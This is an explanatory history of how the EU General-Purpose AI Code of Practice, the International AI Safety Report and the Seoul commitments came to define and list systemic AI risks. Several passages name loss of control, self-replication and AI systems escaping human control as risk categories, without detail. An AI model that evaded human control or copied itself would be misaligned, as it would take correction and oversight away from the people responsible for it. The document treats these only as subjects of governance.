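# How experts and stakeholders fixed the official lists of systemic AI risks

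## What the three documents are and what their risk lists do

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Since 2023, governments, developers and researchers have tried to decide which dangers from the most capable of these models deserve attention first. Three documents did much to settle that question: the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the International AI Safety Report, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They have different authors and readers, and only the Code is tied to a law that carries fines.

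### The three documents

The Code of Practice accompanies the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Commission, the EU's executive, released it on 10 July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, meaning the companies or bodies that develop a model and place it on the market. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains the risk list, is only for providers of the most advanced models. Every such provider that signs must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool that creates no obligations of its own. The obligations come from the Act, which binds providers whether or not they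 sign.

Following the Code does not create a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that a company complies with the Act. Only harmonised standards do, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) overstated the Code's effect when it wrote that the Code offers this presumption. The Code's own objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, say that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

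Signatories have a simpler way to comply, because the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The original Act also let the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, but the EU removed that power when it amended the Act in 2026. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the statute by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the deleted text. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

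The Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the Code only since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The International AI Safety Report is a synthesis of research for policymakers, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments asked for it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the United Nations, nominated the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives the Chair technical feedback. Neither the Report nor the Panel endorses any policy, and according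 to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. The Report does not bind companies, and its one legal channel of influence is modest. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office must take "international approaches" into account when codes are drawn up, but the article does not mention the Report.

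The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are company pledges that the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. Sixteen firms made them at first, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more had joined by February 2025. The companies promised to set limits on "severe risks" from their models, but the text has no fixed list of these risks.

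Bengio welcomed the pledges but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (quoted in Tech Monitor, 2024). There was already some reason to doubt such promises. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the British AI Safety Institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

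### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The Code's list has to fit a legal definition. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, an annotated online copy of that part of the law, also includes the several-part definition of *systemic* risk from Article 3(65).

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities at least as strong as those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore changes with the technology, and an ability that only the best models had in 2024 may be commonplace two years later. (The Seoul summit measured "frontier AI" in much the same way, judging by the definition in Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024).) The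 word "specific" narrows the definition further. Read strictly, it excludes any harm that weaker models cause just as readily, however grave. A looser reading would include an old harm that strong capabilities make markedly worse. The definition does not settle which reading is right.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach (roughly how many people and businesses use them) or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", so the harm need not have happened yet. A very broad range of effects counts, including damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Unequal treatment of job applicants and a chemical attack fit this part of the definition about equally well, but either would still have to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

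Lastly, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer of a model, through the firms that build products on it, to the people who use those products. A flaw in one popular model can appear in many products at once, and the firms that built those products may be unable to fix it.

Regulators still need a way to tell which models have such capabilities, preferably before release. Capability is hard to measure, and according to *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model's full capabilities may become clear only after it is on the market. The lawmakers therefore used the amount of computation spent on training as a stand-in, measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training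 took more than 10^25 of these operations. The count includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data. The European Commission's guidelines treat a language-generating model as general-purpose from 10^23 operations, a hundredth of that threshold.

A provider whose model crosses the line must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It considers factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can operate.

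A fixed threshold was bound to stop matching a definition that changes over time. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold "when necessary". The European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in which the threshold was still 10^25. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

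Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, Article 55 gives its provider four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion.

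Article 55 does not name the risks. Recital 110 offers examples, but a recital only helps to interpret the law. Article 56 leaves the matter to the codes of practice, which should cover "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks" and their sources. This means a code should set out which kinds of harm count, what characterises them, and where they come from. Besides capabilities, CSET gives two examples of sources from the finished Code, which are a model's propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, and the conditions in which it operates, such as how closely humans oversee it. The European Commission's *Recital 116* calls the expected result a "risk taxonomy".

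The elected lawmakers defined systemic risk and left a later drafting process to decide which risks qualify. Under Article 56, the AI Office "may invite" providers and national authorities to take part in that process, and civil society, academia and other industry "may support the process". But the AI Office and the Board are to aim for a code that takes account of everyone with an interest, including the people whom AI affects. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself.

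### The same term in the International AI Safety Report

The Report uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean harms that arise from the wide use of AI across society. The 2026 edition discusses two of them, effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about, and their other two categories are malicious use, where people set out to do damage with AI, and malfunctions, where systems fail or escape control.

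The risk that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon is clearly systemic under the AI Act, since only very capable models could give such help and the damage could be enormous. The Code requires every signatory to assess it. The Report classifies it as malicious use rather than as a systemic risk. Mass unemployment is systemic in the Report's sense, but it fits the Act's definition awkwardly because it would result from millions of employers adopting many different models, some of them ordinary.

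The 2026 Report has a section on weapons and another on cyberattacks, but neither is under "systemic risks". A reader who compares the lists by their headings might wrongly conclude that the Report gives those dangers less weight than the Code does.

### What follows from a place on a list

Signatories of the Code follow a fixed sequence of steps for each required risk. The company writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, gathers outside evidence and runs evaluations for that risk. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and compares the estimate with limits it set beforehand. It is supposed to release the model only if every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. This work takes people and money, and the Code commits signatories to give appropriate resources to those responsible for managing systemic risks. Regulators also focus on the required risks, because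 the Commission checks whether signatories follow the Code.

Companies have been more selective when they decide for themselves which risks to test for. CSET cite a review in which fewer than half of the firms examined reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The Code's list may influence even companies that refuse to sign. CSET argue that the Code usefully indicates the depth and rigour regulators might expect from a provider that complies in another way.

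Listing a risk guarantees that a company will examine it, but guarantees much less about how safe the model will be, because providers decide how much risk is acceptable. The law still covers unlisted risks, since the duty in Article 55 applies to all systemic risks, and the Code requires signatories to look for others beyond the required four. But the company judges whether its model poses any of these other risks, and it has an obvious reason to decide that the model doesn't if finding one could delay a launch.

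Including a risk in the Report gives officials in dozens of countries a published review of the evidence to cite, but imposes none of these duties. Under the Seoul commitments, a company first decides which risks are severe, then bases its tests and limits on that choice.

### What "consensus" can mean

People often call lists like these an expert or international consensus, and "consensus" can refer to at least three procedures. Participants may vote, in which case a majority can override the rest and the count shows how large the minority was. They may adopt a text once nobody objects strongly enough to block it, which gives each participant something like a veto and tends to favour wording everyone can accept. Or a small group of drafters may collect comments and then decide for itself.

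Both the Code and the Report came about in the last of these ways. According to the European Commission, the thirteen experts developed the Code through three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions. The Commission and the member states then confirmed that the finished Code was adequate as a whole, without voting on each risk. Bengio and colleagues state that the Report's writers had "full discretion" over its content and incorporated reviewers' feedback "where appropriate". Each company agreed to the Seoul commitments for itself, but the commitments contained no list of risks.

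Under this procedure, the list can be published unchanged even if a commenter objects to an entry or an omission. The number of people consulted is therefore poor evidence of how many agreed. The successive drafts, the drafters' reasons for changing them, and the objections that some participants published are better evidence.

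## The first government lists of AI risks, 2023

The AI Act gives examples of systemic risk in recital 110, which refers to dangers that "international approaches have so far identified". The recital does not name these approaches, but its wording matches two documents that were only weeks old when EU negotiators reached their deal in December 2023: a code of conduct from the Group of Seven (G7) industrial countries and the declaration from the Bletchley summit. Some of the wording goes back to promises that American companies made to the White House in July 2023.

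### From the White House to the G7

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The companies promised to test their future models adversarially. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists five areas for these tests to cover: help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; the effects of connecting models to tools and physical systems; models' ability to copy themselves; and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. The pledges applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. In the same document, the administration promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct.

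Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, together with the EU, started the G7's "Hiroshima AI process" in May 2023, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. Their digital ministers issued a statement on 7 September, and the G7 leaders welcomed the finished Code of Conduct in a statement on 30 October (G7, 2023). So governments and the EU negotiated its list of risks, although the Code does not name the officials who drafted it. Inflection AI, which had signed the White House commitments, noted in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the Code builds on them.

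The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions for developers. Action 1 is about finding and reducing risks, and has seven entries:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
- offensive cyber capabilities
- risks to health or safety, including from models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
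- models that copy themselves or train other models
- societal risks, such as harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community

The first five of these closely follow the White House list, though the G7 added nuclear risks, critical infrastructure, the training of other models and breaches of law. The last two entries were new. Action 1 does not mention child protection, intellectual property or the climate, so a developer could follow it without testing for risks in any of these areas. All three come up in Action 8, which is about priorities for research and investment.

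The Code is voluntary, and developers who follow it need only "devote attention" to the seven risks "as appropriate". On 1 December the G7's digital ministers issued a further statement on the process. According to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the Code was by then one of four parts of a framework that also included guiding principles, joint projects and a report by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy.

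### The Bletchley Declaration

The Bletchley summit opened two days after the G7 leaders' statement. On its first day, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed a declaration. The UK Government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers two groups of risks in separate paragraphs. The first paragraph is about AI in daily life, such as in housing, employment and justice, where the signatories recognised a need to address human rights, fairness, bias and privacy.

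The other paragraph is about "frontier" AI, mainly general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The signatories said substantial risks could come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", the latter concerning whether systems follow human intentions. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems that might amplify disinformation. They called the issues in the first paragraph "critically important", but their detailed agenda for further work was about frontier risk.

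The summit's eight roundtables took place on the same day. Four were about kinds of risk, and four were about what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains summaries agreed with the chairs:

- The session on misuse, under the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, concluded that systems like GPT-4 made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people.
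- Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the session on unpredictable advances, which expected future systems to keep surprising their makers.
- The session on loss of control, under Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, judged that current systems were relatively easy to control and posed no existential risk. It found too little evidence to rule out such a threat from future ones.
- Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired the session on AI in society, which concluded that known societal risks were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

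The strongest language about existing systems came from the session on society. The UK Government, which hosted the summit, ordered the risks differently in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It described misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", while wider societal issues received "substantive discussion". It also recorded that participants disagreed about which risks to put first. The governments present agreed to support what became the International AI Safety Report.

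### Who was invited, and who complained

Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, had expected about 100 people, split roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. He attributed the limit to the small venue and the wish for a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). About 150 came. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and related organisations, 27 governments besides the host, and seven multilateral bodies, but no trade unions. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) showed that half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States.

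Unions and campaign groups protested before the summit opened. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) announced an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on 30 October. Its signatories included the British and American union federations, the TUC and the AFL-CIO, and Amnesty International. In a passage quoted by UNI Global Union, they called the summit "a closed-door event" that was too concerned with "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of the most advanced systems. They also wrote that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

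In the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Kate Bell of the TUC said AI was already influencing who gets hired and fired, and the group's Abby Burke argued that British public bodies were already using AI in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias. ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* called the guest list "far from inclusive".

The attendee list supports the complaint about unions, but it does include some critics. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, was on it, as were Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, both of which the Open Rights Group lists among the letter's supporters. The British government told the UK Parliament that the summit had brought together "an unprecedented range of attendees". But guests from outside government may have had little chance to change the Declaration at the summit, because governments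 agreed it on the same day as the roundtables.

### How systemic risk entered the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated particular uses of AI and placed few duties on the developers of underlying models. In June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament proposed rules for "foundation models", then the common name for large general-purpose models. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early analysis of the final deal, describes how negotiators moved from that position to a new category of systemic risk. They drew on proposals from the Commission and from Spain, which held the presidency of the Council of member state governments. They also borrowed from the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires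 the largest online platforms to assess systemic risks.

France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of these rules, according to Agence Europe. A presidency note of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), offered a compromise in which all providers would have some duties and providers of models with systemic risk would have more. Codes of practice would be a way to comply.

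The note already defined systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Its definition of those capabilities was the same as in the final Act and close to the Bletchley signatories' description of frontier AI four weeks earlier. The definition of systemic risk covered serious harm to products, capital, services and society, and mentioned national security, public policy and public health, but not fundamental rights. The note had no list of risks like the one in recital 110.

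By 6 December, the day the last round of talks began, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) had added fundamental rights, safety and public security to the definition and included a nearly final version of recital 110. It also cut the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and dropped a separate test based on 10,000 business users. The draft does not record who asked for each change. Parliament had wanted protection for fundamental rights since June, so it is the most likely source of that addition. Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the rules on models within the first 22 hours of talks.

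Under the 6 December draft, a systemic risk needed both a significant market impact due to reach and actual or foreseeable negative effects. The final Act changed "and" to "or", so a dangerous model with few users can also qualify. The role of reach is still open to argument, because Recital 111, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities" but also gives market reach as another ground for treating a model as systemic.

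### Recital 110 beside Hiroshima Action 1

During a dispute over the EU Code, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris wrote in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (2025) that recital 110 is "intentionally and almost entirely taken from Action 1". Lazaro Cabrera and Harris took part in the consultation on the Code, and Caroli had worked on the Act as a European Parliament staffer. The sentence about international approaches in the European Commission's *Recital 110* has eight items that can be compared with the G7's seven.

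| Item in recital 110 | Counterpart in Action 1 | What the EU text changed |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse, or unintended issues of control | None | Took the phrase from the Bletchley Declaration |
| CBRN risks, including lower barriers to weapons | CBRN risks | Dropped the mention of non-state actors |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Offensive cyber capabilities | Dropped the reminder that these can also help defenders |
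| Interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | Risks to health or safety | Kept the examples but dropped "health and/or safety" |
| Self-replication and training other models | Same | Nothing of substance |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | Societal risks | Dropped breaches of law, including data protection law |
| Disinformation or harm to privacy | Threats to democratic values and human rights | Reordered the wording |
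| Chain reactions | Same | Nothing of substance |

Seven of the eight items clearly come from Action 1. Recital 110 even repeats the G7's punctuation slip. The White House wrote of weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use", and both later texts omit the comma after "design". The 6 December draft also used the G7's phrase "devote attention", which the final text changed to "pay attention".

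The seven items make up only about half of the recital's words, so "almost entirely" is too strong for the recital as a whole. An opening sentence gives other examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Part of that sentence resembles wording about online platforms in the November presidency note, which refers to "actual or foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes". Another sentence lists things that affect the level of risk, such as a model's autonomy and how its developer releases it. The item on control is also an exception, because Action 1 mentions self-replication but has no general entry for loss of control, which came into the recital from Bletchley.

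Caroli was in a position to know whether the borrowing was intentional, and the matching text supports the claim. But Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues overstated the Hiroshima Code when they wrote that it "explicitly requires" providers to assess privacy and discrimination risks, because the code is voluntary. The "international approaches" cited in the recital were also less independent of the EU than the phrase suggests. The EU had taken part in the Hiroshima process and joined the Bletchley Declaration, so its negotiators were partly citing texts that the EU had helped to agree.

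Both Action 1 and recital 110 include CBRN risks, cyber offence, self-replication, bias and discrimination, privacy, and disinformation. Neither ranks them, though the EU Code later made some of these risks compulsory to assess and moved others to a lower tier. Neither text mentions jobs or working conditions, the TUC's main concern at Bletchley. Parliament's June 2023 list included the environment, but recital 110 does not.

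The examples in recital 110 also fit poorly with the definition they are meant to illustrate. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compared the new definition with OpenAI's published account of GPT-4's risks, which included bias, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and weapons. It found that most of these risks had already appeared in smaller models. The one newly observed risk came from GPT-4's interaction with other systems, and self-replication was still hypothetical. If "specific" is read strictly, much of the recital's list would fall outside the definition. The paper suggested that the future code of practice could help resolve the problem.

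## How the International AI Safety Report chose its experts, 2023–2024

The governments at Bletchley agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, but Britain alone appointed its chair. Britain's science department commissioned Yoshua Bengio for the role on 2 November 2023, the summit's second day. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. He also advised the British and Canadian governments, according to The Logic's *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*. The UK government's announcement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), does not mention a vote or other candidates.

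The same announcement settled much of the report's design before any other expert had joined. The report would have a "narrowly defined scope", summarise existing research on frontier models, and make no policy recommendations. Britain would provide the secretariat, and a panel of countries' representatives would advise the Chair. The UK government published the remaining rules on 1 February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of principles and procedures in 33 short paragraphs.

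### Who picked whom

The procedures give the Chair "final decision-making authority" over the report's scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording of the final version. He also appoints senior advisers, who guide the writers. Countries choose the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, but the Panel can only advise. It comments on drafts and meets at least twice during work on each report, with the Chair presiding.

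When the British government announced the Panel, Bengio said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", according to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. This overstated their role. Each country could nominate one adviser but had no vote on the report's writers or content.

The secretariat is based in the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body. It recruits writers on the Chair's behalf and advises him on whom to pick. It also collects the Panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits, and advises on making the text suitable for policymakers. So British officials handle every draft, although the Chair can overrule them on the wording. Bengio wrote in his forewords that the government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

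Accounts differ on who wrote these rules. The UK government (2025) later said that the Chair and the Panel agreed on them. But *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says that Britain set them "unilaterally". The government published the rules the same day it announced the Panel, so the members probably accepted a British draft rather than negotiating one.

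The groups grew between the interim edition of May 2024 and the full report of January 2025:

| Group | Who chooses it | May 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Advisory Panel | Countries and international organisations | 32 people | 33 people |
| Writers | The Chair | 16 people | 29 people |
| Senior advisers | The Chair | 26 people | 32 people |
| Outside reviewers | The procedures do not say | 5 British bodies | 33 organisations |

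The original Panel had members from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and the OECD joined later. Three of the countries were in Africa and three were in Latin America. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), lists the members' employers. Half of the 32 members worked for ministries, government agencies or international organisations. Nine were at universities or research institutes, including Yi Zeng, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley. Three worked for companies, among them Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. The other four came from expert councils and national AI centres. These categories overlap a little because some of the research institutes are state bodies.

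One member, the EU's nominee Juha Heikkilä, links the Report directly to the EU Code. By January 2025 he was at the European AI Office, which was then organising the drafting of the Code.

Bengio's writers were less international than the Panel. At least nine of the 16 worked for American organisations, and none had an employer in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Half were at universities and the rest were at research institutes and non-profit groups. None worked for a government or a company building frontier models. The Report does not give the contributors' disciplines, but most of the writers are computer scientists.

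The senior advisers made the group somewhat more varied. They included Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund, academics from Brazil, Chile, China and South Korea, and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the Bletchley session on AI in society. They also disagreed about AI. Stuart Russell has long warned that humans could lose control of advanced systems, while Arvind Narayanan is a prominent sceptic of such forecasts.

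Companies had no formal part in the interim edition. Bengio wrote that he had "intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives" to avoid conflicts of interest, though governments had put three company employees on the Panel. He then invited companies and civil society groups to send evidence for the full report. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) thanks 14 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not OpenAI.

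The 19 civil society reviewers in the full report were mostly think tanks and research institutes. None was a trade union, although unions had complained about their exclusion from Bletchley. Country coverage was also uneven. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) lists four Australian contributors among the 33 reviewing organisations. The procedures do not mention outside reviewers, so they do not require the writers to answer those reviewers' comments.

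### What happens when a panel member objects

The Chair and the secretariat first try to bring the Panel to a consensus. If they can't, the Chair decides. The Panel then receives a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix. A government's nominee can therefore record an objection but cannot delay the report or remove a sentence the Chair wants to keep.

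The procedures let only panel members record a dissent, even though the writers and senior advisers share credit for the report. The Chair also does not have to publish the Panel's comments or explain why he rejected any of them.

A separate principle covers disagreement among experts in general. Reports should make clear where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. An objection can therefore appear in the main text as one of several positions, without attribution. This probably reduces the number of formal dissents, because a member whose view is already in a chapter has less reason to ask for a footnote.

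### The interim report of May 2024

The interim edition came out shortly before the Seoul summit, about six months after Bengio's appointment. It credits 75 experts: the Panel, the writers, the senior advisers and a scientific lead, Sören Mindermann of Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The full report credits 96 people, including Bengio.

Bengio and the writers limited the interim edition to general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as the best of the day, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. They left out "narrow" AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones, while acknowledging that it can cause biased hiring, car crashes and harmful medical advice. They also left out autonomous weapons, which other international bodies were discussing. They limited the scope because the deadline was short and general-purpose AI was progressing quickly. Bengio made the decision after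 the Panel had commented on the scope at an early stage.

The chapter on risks has thirteen entries in three groups:

- **Malicious use:** fake content that harms individuals, disinformation and manipulation of public opinion, cyber offence, and "dual use" science, meaning scientific knowledge that can also help to make weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** products that do not work as users expect, bias and underrepresentation, and loss of control.
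- **Systemic risks, in the Report's sense:** effects on the labour market, a global AI divide, market concentration and single points of failure, environmental damage, loss of privacy, and copyright infringement.

The chapter also covers conditions that make several risks worse at once, such as competition to release products quickly. Unlike recital 110 of the AI Act, its list of risks includes jobs, the environment and copyright.

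The report distinguished between these risks mainly by the strength of the evidence. Scams, fake sexual images and bias were already well documented. The few available studies on biological weapons did not clearly show that AI helped people more than an internet search would. The report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks, and described broad agreement that existing systems were not capable enough to escape human control. It added that future large-scale threats were hard to rule out.

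Those judgements were about the models of early 2024, but they show that strong evidence of present harm did not determine which risks the EU Code later listed as ones that must be assessed. Bias is not on that list, despite the evidence for it.

Much of the disagreement in the interim edition was about the future. Some contributors thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. A key question was whether developers could keep improving models by using more computing power and data, or would need new scientific breakthroughs. Experts also disagreed about how plausible loss of control was, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent. According to the interim edition, these differences often came from different expectations about how fast capabilities would grow, what society would do to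 limit the risks, and how well those measures would work. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* led with these divisions.

Only one panel member recorded a dissent. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, objected that the report's tone was "excessively negative" and could suggest a bleak future whatever anyone did, which might weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also asked future editions to cover regulatory options and AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on. He called it a significant omission that the report lacked material on human rights assessments carried out before developers build and release a system.

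His requests would have been hard to meet in full. The report might have included a neutral survey of regulatory approaches, but its procedures barred recommendations, and the writers had chosen not to discuss policy interventions. More coverage of social harms could also have made the tone darker. Still, his note on human rights was similar to a complaint that campaigners later made about the EU Code.

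The silence of the other 31 members is weak evidence that they agreed. They may have won changes in earlier drafts, settled for a description of their view in the text, or decided that objecting by name was not worth the trouble. The contributors jointly stated that they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major".

### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

Both the British government and Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration. The IPCC is the UN body that assesses climate research. The AI report's procedures, like the IPCC's, call for summarising published science without recommending policy, but unlike the IPCC's, they don't require governments to approve the text.

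At the IPCC, scientists write a long report and a summary for policymakers of about 30 pages. Experts and governments comment on the drafts, and the authors reply to every comment in writing for later publication, according to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet on review. Government delegates and authors then meet, usually for about five days, to approve the summary line by line. Governments accept the long report without debating each line, according to a companion IPCC (2024) fact sheet. The authors may then adjust the report to match the approved summary.

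Any change to the summary must fit the underlying report, and the authors judge whether it does. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) quotes an early IPCC rule for cases where consensus fails: "differing views shall be explained, and, upon request, recorded". Bengio's procedures contain nearly the same rule. But an IPCC delegate can contest a sentence until the meeting finds wording that everyone accepts, whereas Bengio can keep the sentence and note the objection.

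Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries to measure how approval changed them. Each had grown, by between 17% and 53%. The summary they studied most closely had 886 revisions. Its authors made 598 of these before the approval meeting, mainly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The 288 made during the meeting put more weight on policy relevance and on including a fuller range of examples. This suggests that governments do more than water summaries down. Mach and colleagues were not detached observers, though, because one of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group behind that summary, and the team itself decided what purpose each revision had served.

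They also found serious losses in the most politically sensitive parts. The 2014 summary on cutting emissions lost three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Hughes says governments cared so much about the groupings because they affect which countries have to cut emissions. In a later round, Finland wanted the summary to identify fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

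Consensus may also make findings too cautious. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* argues that the IPCC tends to leave out high-end estimates to avoid public disagreement. That would be a particular problem for AI, where the most serious risks on the list are also among the least certain. With line-by-line approval, a government with large AI companies could have softened the interim edition's section on market concentration, whereas Bengio's rules allowed it only to request changes.

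Yet approval gives weaker countries some power. Hughes found that the United States, Germany and Britain supplied about a third of the authors who drafted recent IPCC summaries, and that poorer countries often lacked the staff to review drafts thoroughly. But developing countries can use the approval meeting to challenge how scientists from richer countries have framed the problem. The AI Report's group of writers was even more concentrated in 2024, and a panel member from Kenya or Brazil had no comparable way to insist on a change.

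Governments also find it harder to disown a text when they have argued over each sentence. The AI Report relies on looser support. According to the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, panel members are expected to share and promote the findings in their own countries.

The greatest advantage of Bengio's method is speed. Pouget and colleagues write that an IPCC cycle usually takes five to seven years. It is also far larger, with 782 authors and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*.

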